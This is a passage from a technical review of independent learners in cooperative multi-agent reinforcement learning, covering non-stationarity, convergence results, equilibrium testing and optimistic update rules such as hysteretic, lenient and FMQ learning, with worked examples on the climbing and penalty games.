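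Single-agent theory also requires the Markov property, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat showed in *The world of independent learners is not Markovian* (2011) how learning partners break this property. The matching game, for example, has a single state. If A has played a0 for the last hundred rounds, B has probably learned b0, and playing a0 again earns a reward of 10. If A has played a1 instead, B has probably learned b1, and playing a0 earns nothing. The state and A's action are the same in both cases, but the reward depends on the history.

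Laurent and colleagues identified two conditions for the loss of the Markov property. Different histories must lead the partner to different policies, and the partner's actions must have effects that the agent can observe. The problem is less severe when the partner ends up with the same policy whatever happens. Adding the partner's Q-table to the state would restore the Markov property in the matching game, but an independent learner cannot see that table.

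Similar changes can occur after training, when people and other systems adapt to an agent that has stopped learning. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this endogenous non-stationarity. They argue that the harder an agent exploits regularities in past behaviour, the sooner others have reason to change that behaviour.

### How quickly a learner can follow its partner

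Suppose that B has been playing b0 90% of the time, so that A correctly values a0 at 9, and that B then drops to 10%. The true value of a0 is now 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further try of a0 removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n tries A's estimate averages

1 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

which is 4.8 after 7 tries, just past halfway. A learner that instead averages all its past rewards, and has already tried a0 1,000 times, needs another 1,000 tries to get halfway.

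Averaging corresponds to a learning rate of 1/n, which satisfies the conditions of Claus and Boutilier's convergence theorem but makes a learner very slow to respond to a change in its partner's play. A constant rate keeps the learner responsive, but its estimates never stop fluctuating. While B plays b0 90% of the time, A's estimate for a0 has a standard deviation of about 0.7 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.2 at a rate of 0.01. At the lower rate, however, A needs 69 tries to move its estimate halfway to a new value.

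An agent also takes more rounds to detect a change in an action it rarely tries. An agent that prefers a0 and explores at a rate of 10% tries a0 in 95% of rounds, so it detects within about eight rounds that a0 has become worse. If it prefers a1, it tries a0 in only 5% of rounds, and the same seven tries take about 140 rounds. Independent learners therefore abandon an action that has stopped working much sooner than they return to one that has started working again.

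### Noise from the other agents' exploration

Even partners that have stopped learning make an agent's rewards vary if they still explore. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Matignon and colleagues call the probability that at least one agent explores in a given round the global exploration. When each agent explores with probability ε = 0.1, the global exploration is 0.19 for 2 agents, 0.41 for 5 and 0.65 for 10. When an agent in a team of ten takes its own best action, at least one of its partners is still exploring in 61% of rounds. To keep that team's global exploration at 10%, each agent would have to explore in only about 1% of rounds, so it would learn little about its other actions.

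A learner that reacts to a partner's exploratory action as if the partner had changed its policy can make the partner change it. Suppose that A and B have settled on a0 and b0, and that A values a0 at 10 and a1 at 6. B explores once, and the mismatch earns nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, A's estimate for a0 falls to 5, so A switches to a1. B's preferred action then earns nothing, so B starts to change too. Matignon and colleagues call this vicious circle the alter-exploration problem. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's estimate would fall only to 9, and A would switch only after five mismatches in a row.

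A high learning rate helps an agent adapt when its partner's policy changes, but it also makes the agent react more to the partner's exploration. Having all agents explore only during the same periods can ease this conflict, an idea Matignon and colleagues credit to Brafman and Tennenholtz. Rewards from the periods without exploration then reflect only the partners' actual policies. The agents need a common schedule, which is easy to arrange in a simulator.

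### Stored experience that no longer applies

Deep Q-learning stores past steps in a replay memory and trains the network on random samples from it. This reuses each step many times and keeps the network from adjusting too closely to the latest ones. When the partners are also learning, though, the memory still holds steps from before they changed their behaviour. If A's memory holds the last 1,000 tries of a0 when B drops from 90% to 10%, the average reward in the memory takes 500 new tries to move halfway to its new value, however high A's learning rate is.

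Early work on deep multi-agent learning limited the replay memory to recent steps or did without one. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the memory and correct it. Their first method gives each stored step an importance weight equal to the probability that the partners would take the recorded actions now, divided by the probability when the step was stored.

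In the matching game, suppose the memory holds 100 tries of a0 from when B played b0 90% of the time, and B now plays it 10% of the time. In 90 of those tries, B played b0 and A received 10. Each of these now gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. In the other 10, B played b1 and A received nothing, and each gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The total weights are 10 and 90, so the weighted average reward is 1, which is the new value of a0. But ten tries now carry 90% of the weight, so a few unusual ones can distort the estimate. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2 to limit this, but the cap introduces another error. In this example, it would raise the estimate from 1 to 3.3.

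Their second method leaves the memory unchanged and adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input, made up of the training iteration number and the exploration rate at the time. The network can then learn that a0 was worth 9 early in training and is worth 1 now. Ideally the input would describe the partners' policies in full, but their networks have far too many weights. Foerster and colleagues reasoned that the policies in the memory form a single sequence, so labeling the position in that sequence should be enough.

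They tested both methods on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with three or five soldiers against an equal number controlled by the game. Each agent commanded one soldier and saw only the area around it. The agents shared a reward for damage to the enemy and, at the end, for their own team's remaining health.

Agents without a replay memory did poorly, and plain replay beat them in every comparison, although Foerster and colleagues had expected outdated experience to be a serious obstacle. With feed-forward networks, which see only the current observation, importance weights helped slightly and fingerprints helped a great deal. Combining the two did not help further. The gains were smaller with recurrent networks, which remember earlier observations, and in the three-soldier battles neither method improved them. A recurrent network can partly work out the age of an episode, since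 random moves by its teammates suggest that training was at an early stage.

*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a later remedy in which all agents store and sample the same stretches of an episode together, so that each learns from its own view of the same events. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO largely avoid the problem because they discard their data after a few updates. PPO also clips each update to limit how far the policy moves. For methods that reuse old data, Garrido-Merchán advises correcting for changes in the other agents' policies as well as in the learner's own.

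### What is proved for common-payoff games with many states

Non-stationarity removes the single-agent proof, but it does not make convergence impossible. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that independent policy-gradient learners reach an approximate equilibrium in a class of games that includes every common-payoff game. In a Markov potential game there is a single function Φ of all the agents' policies such that, whenever agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ and the others keep theirs,

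Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected discounted reward and π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies. When all agents share a payoff, Φ is the team's expected reward.

In the proof, each agent adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. By the equation, that direction also raises Φ fastest, so the agents' combined adjustments are one step of gradient ascent on Φ. If the steps are small enough, Φ rises until it levels off. No agent can then gain by changing its policy alone, because with its partners' policies fixed, its problem has no suboptimal points where gradient ascent would stop.

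The matching game shows why the steps must be small. Suppose A plays a0 and B plays b1. Each would do better to switch if the other stayed put, but if both switch completely they mismatch again, and this can repeat forever. Now suppose A plays a0 90% of the time, B plays b0 20% of the time, and both adjust gradually. A drifts towards a1 and B towards b0, but B moves faster because A favours a0 more strongly than B favours b1. B passes 50% while A still plays a0 about three-quarters of the time. A then moves back towards a0, and they settle on a0 and b0.

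With exact gradients, the bound on the number of updates needed to come within ε of an equilibrium grows as 1/ε². When the agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, it grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. These bounds are far too loose to predict the length of a training run. For two agents with four actions each, ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, the exact-gradient bound exceeds ten billion updates even if its two remaining constants equal 1. The theorem also guarantees only that the agents reach an approximate equilibrium at some point during the run, and it applies to policies that list a separate probability for every action in every state, not to neural networks.

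The equilibrium may be a poor one. Φ also levels off at (b, b) in the climbing game, where the agents earn 7 instead of 11. Two agents that start the matching game by tossing fair coins have a gradient of exactly zero, so with exact gradients their expected payoff would stay at 5 forever. Sampling errors would eventually move them away from that point, but would not move agents away from (b, b) in the climbing game.

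If a designer gives the agents different rewards, checking each state separately is not enough to show that the game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues construct a game with two states. One always gives agent A a reward of 2, and the other always gives agent B a reward of 2, whatever the agents do. Neither state involves conflict on its own. But the agents' actions determine which state comes next, and each agent gets more reward in the state that favors it, so the game as a whole is competitive.

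Recent work relaxes the requirements in different ways. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers games in which the equation for Φ holds only up to an error α, such as those that add small individual bonuses to a team reward. It bounds Nash regret, the amount an agent could gain by changing its policy alone, averaged over the run. Low Nash regret means that the agents spend most of the run near an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one.

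*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers agents that only partly observe their own states, provided that no agent's actions affect another's state. The agents reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating, but the computation and experience they need grow quasi-polynomially, which is faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but slower than exponentially. This result, too, does not guarantee which equilibrium they reach.

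### Weaker guarantees for other games

In zero-sum games, every equilibrium has the same value, so reaching one is enough. But learners with equal step sizes can circle around an equilibrium instead of reaching it. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) prevents this by making one player learn far more slowly than the other. The fast player always stays close to a best reply, so the slow player learns to do well against best replies.

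The players must agree beforehand who will be slow. Leaving constants aside, the two step sizes in the theorem differ by a factor of about 30,000 for ε = 0.1. The guarantee covers only the slow player, and it holds for that player's policies on average over the run, not for the final policy. Researchers have since obtained guarantees for both players' final policies. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) continues that work for players that observe only the outcomes of their own actions. It cites a 2025 lower bound for the single-state case, under which the distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks no faster than t^(−1/4). At that rate, halving the distance takes 16 times as many rounds.

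For games with arbitrary rewards, the available guarantees mostly concern regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed policy against the others' actual play. If every agent's average regret approaches zero, their play over the whole run approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy.

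Agents can have low regret even when training has not settled. Two agents that play a0 and b0 for a hundred rounds, then a1 and b1 for a hundred, and so on, have no regret, since either fixed action would have earned about half as much. Agents can also have low regret while doing poorly. Agents that toss fair coins in the matching game have no regret on average with a score of 5, and agents that stay at (b, b) in the climbing game have no regret either.

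Yorulmaz and colleagues give a method for independent learners to reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in any discounted game in quasi-polynomial time. They also prove that, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no method can do this in polynomial time for all such games. For tasks of H steps, their bound on the error shrinks as T^(−3/(3H+1)) over T episodes. Halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H is 1, and about 1,300 times as many when H is 10.

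*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) obtains a much better rate when each agent's actions affect only its own state, although rewards may depend on all agents' actions. Average regret then falls roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as long. The agents' final policies reach an approximate equilibrium only under an additional stability condition, which also makes that equilibrium unique. The matching game cannot meet this condition because it has three equilibria.

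### Evaluating without exploration, over several runs

The score during training reflects both the quality of the policies and the points lost to exploration. Suppose a team of ten scores 10 when every member does its part and 0 otherwise. If each member explores 10% of the time and any exploratory action spoils the round, a team with perfect policies averages about 3.5. Researchers can measure the policies separately by saving them at intervals and scoring the saved copies with exploration and learning switched off.

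For Q-learners, switching off exploration means always taking the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient agent may randomise because that is its best policy, so the evaluation should sample actions from that policy, as the agent will in use. It also helps to check that the task still works with exploration off. Tampuu and colleagues left 1% of actions random, and without these the Pong agents that avoided serving would never have started a rally.

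The score can stay steady while the policies change, as it did for the agents that switched together between two matches. The share of states in which an agent's preferred action has changed since the last saved version is a more direct measure. If that share drops to zero, the reason may only be that the learning rate is almost zero. Training for a while at a higher rate will show whether the preferred actions stay the same.

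One run shows only where one pair of learners ended up, so the designer should repeat training with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the exploratory actions. Rarer outcomes take more runs to detect. The independent Q-learners that Matignon and colleagues tuned for the climbing game reached the best outcome in 16% of trials. At that rate, five runs would miss it 42% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 18 runs. Ten successes in a row are also weak evidence of reliability, since a method that fails in 26% of runs would still produce them about 5% of the time.

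An evaluation should list the score of each run separately. If half the runs of the penalty game end at 10 and half at 2, the average is 6, which no pair earned. Widely separated scores suggest that the learners are reaching different equilibria, though different equilibria can also give equal scores.

### Freezing all agents but one

A designer can test directly whether the agents have reached an equilibrium. Once all agents but one stop learning, single-agent methods work as intended for the one that remains. The test has four steps:

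1. Save all the policies and measure the team's score without exploration.
2. Freeze every agent except one, so that the others neither learn nor explore.
3. Train that agent again, once from its current policy and once from scratch, and measure the new score.
4. Restore the saved policies and repeat the test for each of the other agents.

If any agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, the team is not at an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán recommends adding up the most each agent could gain this way. This sum, known as NashConv, is zero only at an equilibrium.

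Suppose training in the climbing game stops at (c, c), where both agents earn 5. Retraining agent 2 brings no gain, because c is its best reply to c, but retraining agent 1 raises the score to 6, because agent 1 switches to b. The test therefore has to include every agent. The frozen partner also has to stop exploring. If it still explored 20% of the time, agent 1 would expect 4.3 from c and only 3.7 from b, and the test would miss the gain.

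Finding no gain is weaker evidence than finding one, because the retrained agent may have failed to find a better policy. Training a new agent from scratch is a way to check for this. If the new agent cannot match the old score, the retraining was too short or explored too little to count as evidence. The agent can explore heavily during this test, since its partners' policies will not change in response.

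A gain also has to exceed the noise in the measurements. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 across episodes, and the designer averages 100 episodes before retraining and 100 after, a difference of less than about 1.4 could easily be chance.

When the agents share a network, the designer has to train a separate copy, because training the shared network would change the partners too. This can expose a limit of the shared policy. In the game that rewards two agents for taking different actions, a shared policy that always plays a0 scores 0, and retraining one agent's copy raises the score to 10.

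An inferior equilibrium passes the test. At (b, b) in the climbing game, neither agent can gain by changing its action alone, although the reward at (a, a) is 4 higher. A stricter version of the test retrains two agents together, as a single learner that chooses both their actions. It would find (a, a) here, but retraining two agents may not be enough for larger teams. The three robots that leave the crate on the ground would improve their score only if all three lifted it, so the designer would have to retrain them all at once.

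## Changing the learning rule to avoid inferior outcomes

Plain Q-learners miss the best outcome of the climbing game because they average their rewards, and a few rewards of −30 outweigh the 11 that the pair could earn. Without changing the game, a designer can change the update rule to give low rewards less weight while the agents remain independent learners. But a low reward may be due to chance rather than the partner's action, in which case an agent that ignores it will overrate its own action.

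### Keeping only the best result

Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller took this idea to its limit in 2000 with distributed Q-learning. Each agent assumes that its partners will learn to do their part, so it never lowers an estimate:

Qmax(s, a) ← max{ Qmax(s, a), r + γ max Qmax(s′, b) }

The inner maximum is over the agent's own actions b in the next state s′. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates rise to 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c once it has received the best reward in each row, and they stay there whatever its partner does next. The estimates have to start at the lowest possible reward, because one that starts too high would never come down. This rules out the overly high starting estimates that made Sekaran and Sen's block pushers explore.

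Two agents can both have high estimates for the best actions and still fail to coordinate. In the penalty game, a and c can each earn 10, and agents that choose between them at random incur the penalty half the time, as Claus and Boutilier's optimistic explorers did. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore let an agent change its preferred action only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. Suppose the pair first earns 10 when both play a. Both agents raise their estimate for a in the same round and switch to it. If they later explore and earn 10 by both playing c, neither switches, because the estimate for c only equals the estimate for a.

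Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method finds the best joint policy in deterministic common-payoff games, where the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. The guarantee doesn't hold when rewards are random. Suppose that (b, b) in the climbing game gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 7. The estimate for b rises to 14 the first time the agents receive that reward, while the estimate for a can never exceed 11. The agents then settle on b and receive an average of 7.

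### Learning faster from good results

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, gives low rewards less weight but does not ignore them. The agent computes the usual error, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a), and then uses one of two learning rates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ if δ is positive or zero

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + βδ if δ is negative

with β smaller than α. With equal rates this is plain Q-learning, and with β = 0 the estimates never fall.

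Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, and suppose that agent 1 faces a partner that picks its actions uniformly at random. Action a then brings 11, −30 and 0 equally often. Its estimate stops drifting where the upward and downward updates balance:

0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × [ (Q + 30) + (Q − 0) ]

The solution is Q = 0.8 / 0.12, or about 6.67. The same calculation for the other two actions reverses the ranking that plain averages give.

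| Agent 1's estimate | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Hysteretic | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |
| Highest reward | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Agent 2 also ranks action a first, at 6.67, ahead of c at 5.42 and b at 3.33. Both agents rank a first only if the downward rate is less than a seventh of the upward rate.

These figures hold only while the partner plays at random. If agent 2 plays c in 90% of rounds and a and b in 5% each, agent 1's estimates settle at about 5.9 for b, 4.9 for c and 2.8 for a. The agents therefore have to learn a's value while both still try it often. Matignon and colleagues found that hysteretic learners need a schedule that gradually reduces exploration, and that the best β depends on this schedule, because agents have to be more optimistic when their partners explore more.

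Hysteretic learners also overestimate actions with random rewards. If both agents always play b and receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, the estimate for b settles around 12.7, where 0.1 × (14 − Q) = 0.01 × Q. That is higher than the 11 available from (a, a), although the average reward for b is only 7. Lowering β protects a learner from its partner's mistakes but makes this overestimate worse.

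### Counting how often the best result recurs

Two coordinated agents will receive an action's best reward every time if that reward depends only on what the partner does, but only sometimes if it was due to chance. Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko used this difference in 2002 in a method called frequency maximum Q-value (FMQ). Matignon and colleagues later developed recursive FMQ, which is more robust to the partner's exploration.

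A recursive FMQ agent keeps three numbers for each action: the ordinary estimate Q, the highest reward so far Qmax, and an estimate F of how often the action brings that highest reward. It values the action at

E = (1 − F) × Q + F × Qmax

A new highest reward resets F to 1. F then moves slightly towards 1 whenever the agent receives that reward again, and slightly towards 0 whenever it receives less. As in distributed Q-learning, the agent changes its preferred action only when another action has a higher value.

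When two agents first play (a, a) in the climbing game, both reset F to 1 and value a at 11. They keep playing it, so F stays close to 1. If they instead settle on b, which earns 14 or 0, F falls towards 0.5 and Q towards 7. This gives E = 10.5, slightly less than the 11 for a.

The margin depends on the size of the lucky reward. If (b, b) paid 20 or −6, its average would still be 7, but the agents would value b at 13.5 and prefer it. Recursive FMQ also works only in games with a single state. In games with more states, the value of an action includes estimates of later rewards, which keep changing during training, so an agent would have no stable maximum whose occurrences it could count.

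### Forgiving a partner's early mistakes

A partner makes most of its mistakes early in training, while it is still exploring. Lenient learners therefore ignore most low rewards at first and gradually come to use them all. Panait, Sullivan and Luke first presented this method in 2006 and gave the full version in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (2013).

Each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate. It learns from a lower reward with probability

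0.01 + 2.5^(−2T)

capped at 1. For roughly the first thousand tries of an action, this is about 1%. It reaches 17% after about 1,240 tries and 84% after about 1,700. From then on the agent behaves almost like a plain Q-learner for that action, but it remains lenient about actions it has rarely tried.

Panait and colleagues show how this helps in a version of the climbing game where every reward is random. Both agents first estimate the value of b at about 14, its highest possible reward. As they keep playing b, its temperature drops, so they start to count its low rewards and the estimate falls. They then try other actions. They are still lenient about a, so its good rewards raise its estimate, and both agents switch to it. Once they play a together regularly, its estimate settles at its true average.

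Letting lenience decline also worked better than keeping it constant in evolutionary algorithms that evolve each agent's actions separately. Panait and colleagues scored each action by its best result with several partners, on a reward surface with a broad hill of height 950 and a narrow peak of height 1,050. With one partner per action, the algorithm averaged 960, close to the height of the broad hill. The best constant number of partners averaged 1,042. Using ten partners for the first five generations and two afterwards averaged 1,047 with the same number of evaluations. The declining schedule also did well on three other test surfaces, but made no clear difference on a fifth, which had many small peaks.

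### How the rules compare in small games

Matignon and colleagues tested most of these rules on the penalty game and three versions of the climbing game. In the partly random version, (b, b) pays 14 or 0. In the fully random version, every joint action has two equally likely rewards. For example, (a, a) pays 10 or 12, while a mismatch between a and b pays 5 or −65. The table shows how many of 500 trials ended at a best joint action. A dash means they did not run the test.

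| Rule | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The hysteretic learners used the same rates as in the example above, 0.1 and 0.01. Against a random partner in the fully random game, their estimates balance at about 9.2 for c, 8.3 for b and 7.0 for a. The random rewards restore the ranking that made plain Q-learners start with c, which explains why the hysteretic learners failed completely in the last column.

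Matignon and colleagues also tested WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast"), a method designed for competitive games. An agent changes its policy quickly when it is doing worse than its average policy would, and slowly when it is doing better. This makes the agent steadier when its partner explores, but does not compensate for low average rewards. WoLF-PHC never reached the best outcome in either the penalty game with k = −100 or the ordinary climbing game.

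Plain Q-learning's 97% success rate in the penalty game required a carefully tuned exploration schedule. Changing only how fast exploration declined raised its success rate from 0% to 96.6%. Distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ did as well or better with constant exploration, set so that at least one agent explored in 10% of rounds. This is a practical advantage because a designer who does not know the best outcome cannot easily tell whether a schedule is good.

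Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learning because it was too hard to tune and, in their view, performed about as well as FMQ. The results of Panait and colleagues suggest that this view underestimates lenient learning. After 7,500 rounds, their lenient learners reached (a, a) in 99.2% of runs of the ordinary climbing game, 99.9% of the partly random one and 93.5% of the fully random one. The original FMQ reached it in only about 40% of runs of the fully random game, even after Panait and colleagues had searched extensively for good settings.

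Their 93.5% is not directly comparable with the 58% for recursive FMQ, because the two groups used different payoffs. When agent 1 plays c and agent 2 plays b, the reward averages 6 in Matignon's version and 0 in Panait's. Action c is therefore less attractive to agent 1 in Panait's game.

None of these rules makes learners in separate training runs settle on the same convention. In a penalty game with k = −10, Panait's lenient learners always reached an outcome worth 10, (a, a) in 49% of runs and (c, c) in 51%.

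### More agents and longer tasks

With larger teams, the results depended even more on whether the rewards were random. In the extended penalty game for two to five agents, every rule succeeded in at least 91% of trials when rewards were fixed. In the random version, the inferior outcome gave a reward of either 12 or 6, while the best one always gave 10.

| Agents | Plain Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
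|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 98% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 56% | 94% |

Distributed Q-learning always failed here because it judges an action by the highest reward it has received, and the inferior outcome sometimes paid 12, more than the best outcome's 10. Each failure lost little reward, though, since the inferior outcome paid 9 on average. These percentages measure how well a rule separates two similar averages under noise more than how much reward a team would lose.

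Agents may avoid an early action because of what might go wrong later, and an optimistic rule can also help prevent this. In the game where one agent chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a risky one, a penalty of 100 had cut plain Q-learning's success to 6%, but distributed and hysteretic learners found the best outcome in all 200 trials. When the safe route paid either 14 or 0 instead of a fixed 7, distributed learners always took the safe route, and hysteretic learners reached the best outcome in only 39% of trials.

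In the pursuit task, two predators chase a prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. To capture it, one predator must move onto the prey while the other stands next to it. Both predators receive 10 for a capture and lose 50 if one attacks without support or both enter the same cell. The prey moves randomly, and a predator's move goes as intended only 80% of the time.

After 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps, hysteretic and WoLF-PHC learners made around 40 captures per trial and distributed learners around 25. Plain Q-learners made the fewest, and their policies kept changing, but they also incurred the fewest penalties, 2.3 per trial, compared with 3.3 for hysteretic learners and 6.1 for distributed ones. Captures alone would make distributed Q-learning look much better than it was, because at 50 points per penalty, the distributed learners lost about 305 points per trial and gained only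 about 250 from captures. The hysteretic learners gained about 400 points and lost 167.

Optimism helped less when noise was the main problem. In a version with four predators that saw each other only roughly, distributed learners failed to coordinate. Plain Q-learners and hysteretic learners made their first captures at about the same time, but the plain Q-learners then improved faster. WoLF-PHC had the best average, although two of its five runs ended without any captures.

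Matignon and colleagues also trained 270 actuators to move an object across a surface. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners took about 20 steps, compared with 3 for the best policy without noise. Hysteretic learners were about as fast but hit the penalised edges more often. At most 16 actuators could affect the object at once, so the large number of agents mattered less than it might seem.

### Hysteretic and lenient deep Q-networks

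Researchers extended both hysteretic and lenient learning to deep Q-networks in 2017 and 2018. In the hysteretic version, the network learns less from steps that would lower its estimates. The lenient version uses a separate temperature T for each pair of observation and action, and skips an update that would lower the estimate with probability

1 − e^(−KT)

where K is a constant. With K = 1, the agent skips 63% of such updates at a temperature of 1 and about 10% at a temperature of 0.1. The replay memory stores this probability with each step, so an early mistake by the partner gets the same leniency when the agent replays it later.

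Palmer and colleagues tested both methods on a multi-step version of the climbing game. Two firefighters in a grid world each pick up an explosive device, a fire extinguisher or a fire blanket, which correspond to actions a, b and c. The firefighters can't change their equipment afterwards. They then have to find the fire and stand next to it together. Two explosives earn a reward of 0.8, two extinguishers 0.6 and two blankets 0.4, while an explosive and an extinguisher together earn −1.

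In one layout, the agents could see each other choose, so one could more easily avoid a mismatch by waiting for the other to choose and then picking the matching item. In the other layout, they chose in separate rooms. Palmer and colleagues ran each method 30 times in each setting.

With fixed rewards, hysteretic agents tended to choose the explosives if they gave downward updates half the usual weight, but came to favour the blankets at nine-tenths. Random rewards made the more optimistic hysteretic agents choose inferior equipment more often. Lenient agents did better, but struggled in the separate rooms when all rewards were random, and also when ten civilians wandered around and blocked the way.

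If lenient agents' temperatures fell quickly, the agents began averaging while mismatches were still common, and underrated the explosives. If the temperatures fell slowly, lucky rewards still misled the agents after 10,000 episodes. The size of the task made this harder. Palmer and colleagues estimated that it had about 16 million pairs of situation and action, each needing enough visits to cool. In a simpler version with a single fire location, agents learned to use the explosives sooner when they could reach the fire from fewer cells.

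### Discarding failed episodes

To escape this dilemma, Palmer and colleagues developed negative update intervals, which filters whole episodes before they enter the replay memory. For each type of equipment, an agent records the highest total reward it has earned in an episode and a lower limit that starts at the same value. The limit falls slowly, and only after episodes that come close to the highest reward. The agent discards any episode whose total reward is below this limit or more than one standard deviation below its recent average with that equipment.

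The aim is to accept low rewards due to chance while discarding the much lower ones that follow a mismatch. A lenient agent eventually learns from all its mismatches, but this agent continues to discard them. It also has a separate memory of 100 episodes for each type of equipment, so it does not forget how to use an item it has stopped choosing.

Most runs ended with both agents choosing explosives, in both layouts and with all three kinds of rewards. The exceptions were mainly a few runs with fully random rewards in separate rooms. With civilians in the way, the estimate for the extinguisher often rose above that for the explosive, and the agents made mismatched choices for long periods before recovering.

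The method needs more information about the task than the other rules do. Mismatches must give a lower reward than the worst result of successful coordination, or the filter can't separate the two. Someone also has to tell the agent which episodes count as the same choice. This was easy for equipment, but would be much harder for, say, two robots whose strategies differ only in how they move.

### Optimistic policy gradients

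Policy-gradient methods can also make a good action less likely after a partner's mistake. They raise or lower an action's probability according to its advantage, which is how much better the result was than the agent expected. If an agent in the climbing game expects 5, plays action a and receives −30, the action's advantage is −35, so the agent becomes less likely to play it again.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sets all negative advantages to zero. The agent above would ignore the −30, but if it later received 11, the advantage of 6 would make action *a* more likely. The probability of *a* can still fall, because reinforcing *b* or *c* leaves less probability for the other actions. A less extreme version multiplies negative advantages by a number between 0 and 1, much as hysteretic learning uses a smaller learning rate for negative updates.

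Zhao and colleagues applied this change to MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In 25-round episodes of the climbing game, optimistic agents earned 275 (11 per round), while ordinary MAPPO earned 175 (7 per round). In the penalty game, with penalties from 25 to 100, optimistic agents earned 10 per round and ordinary MAPPO earned 2. Two methods designed to improve exploration did no better than ordinary MAPPO in these games. Trying action a more often doesn't help an agent that still lowers the probability of a after each mismatch.

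Across 19 tasks, including simulated robots and the cooking game Overcooked, the optimistic method beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it ignored much of its data.

Zhao and colleagues also trained hysteretic deep Q-networks on Overcooked. The more optimistic networks had higher value estimates, and the most optimistic scored worst. A Q-network's update uses its highest estimate for the next state, so an error that makes one action look too good spreads to earlier states. Hysteretic learning corrects such errors slowly because it takes smaller steps when lowering an estimate. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating advantages from the current policy's play.

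Their method is still vulnerable to lucky rewards, a problem they left for future work. It also uses centralised training, because MAPPO learns a shared estimate of how good each state is, so the results do not show how well fully independent agents would do with the same change. *HPO* (2026), short for Hysteretic Policy Optimization, is a more recent use of the idea. It addresses tasks in which rewards are rare, and cites hysteretic Q-learning alongside work on training language models.

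### Imagining a better partner

Under the rules described so far, an agent has to wait until its partner happens to choose the right action. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces MaxMax Q-learning, in which each agent instead predicts what could happen if its partner chose that action. Training remains fully independent.

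Each agent learns a range for the next state, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the states that have followed the same action before. Much of this variation comes from the other agents. The agent draws sample states from the range, 15 in most of the experiments, and adds the state that actually occurred. It estimates the reward and future value of each and updates its Q-value using the best one. If a partner has sometimes followed it to a target and sometimes stayed behind, the agent learns from the case where the partner followed.

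In one task, two agents had to enter a circle around a target together and received a penalty if only one was inside. The table gives average returns over eight training runs; higher (less negative) returns are better. All three methods trained the agents independently.

| Penalty for entering alone | MaxMax | Hysteretic | No optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −15.7 | −19.1 | −30.9 |
| 0.5 | −18.0 | −50.1 | −60.3 |

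With the small penalty, MaxMax did somewhat better than hysteretic learning, and the 95% confidence intervals of their averages did not overlap. With the larger penalty, only MaxMax learned the task reliably.

Zhu and colleagues derived the method for deterministic environments. In a random environment, the agent would credit its partner for a good next state that resulted from luck, as a distributed Q-learner would. However, they found that MaxMax still beat the alternatives in a random version of one game. The method also requires the partner's behaviour to affect the next state, because the agent predicts rewards from states. The climbing game has only one state, so the agent would have nothing to predict.

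### Losing cooperation after finding it

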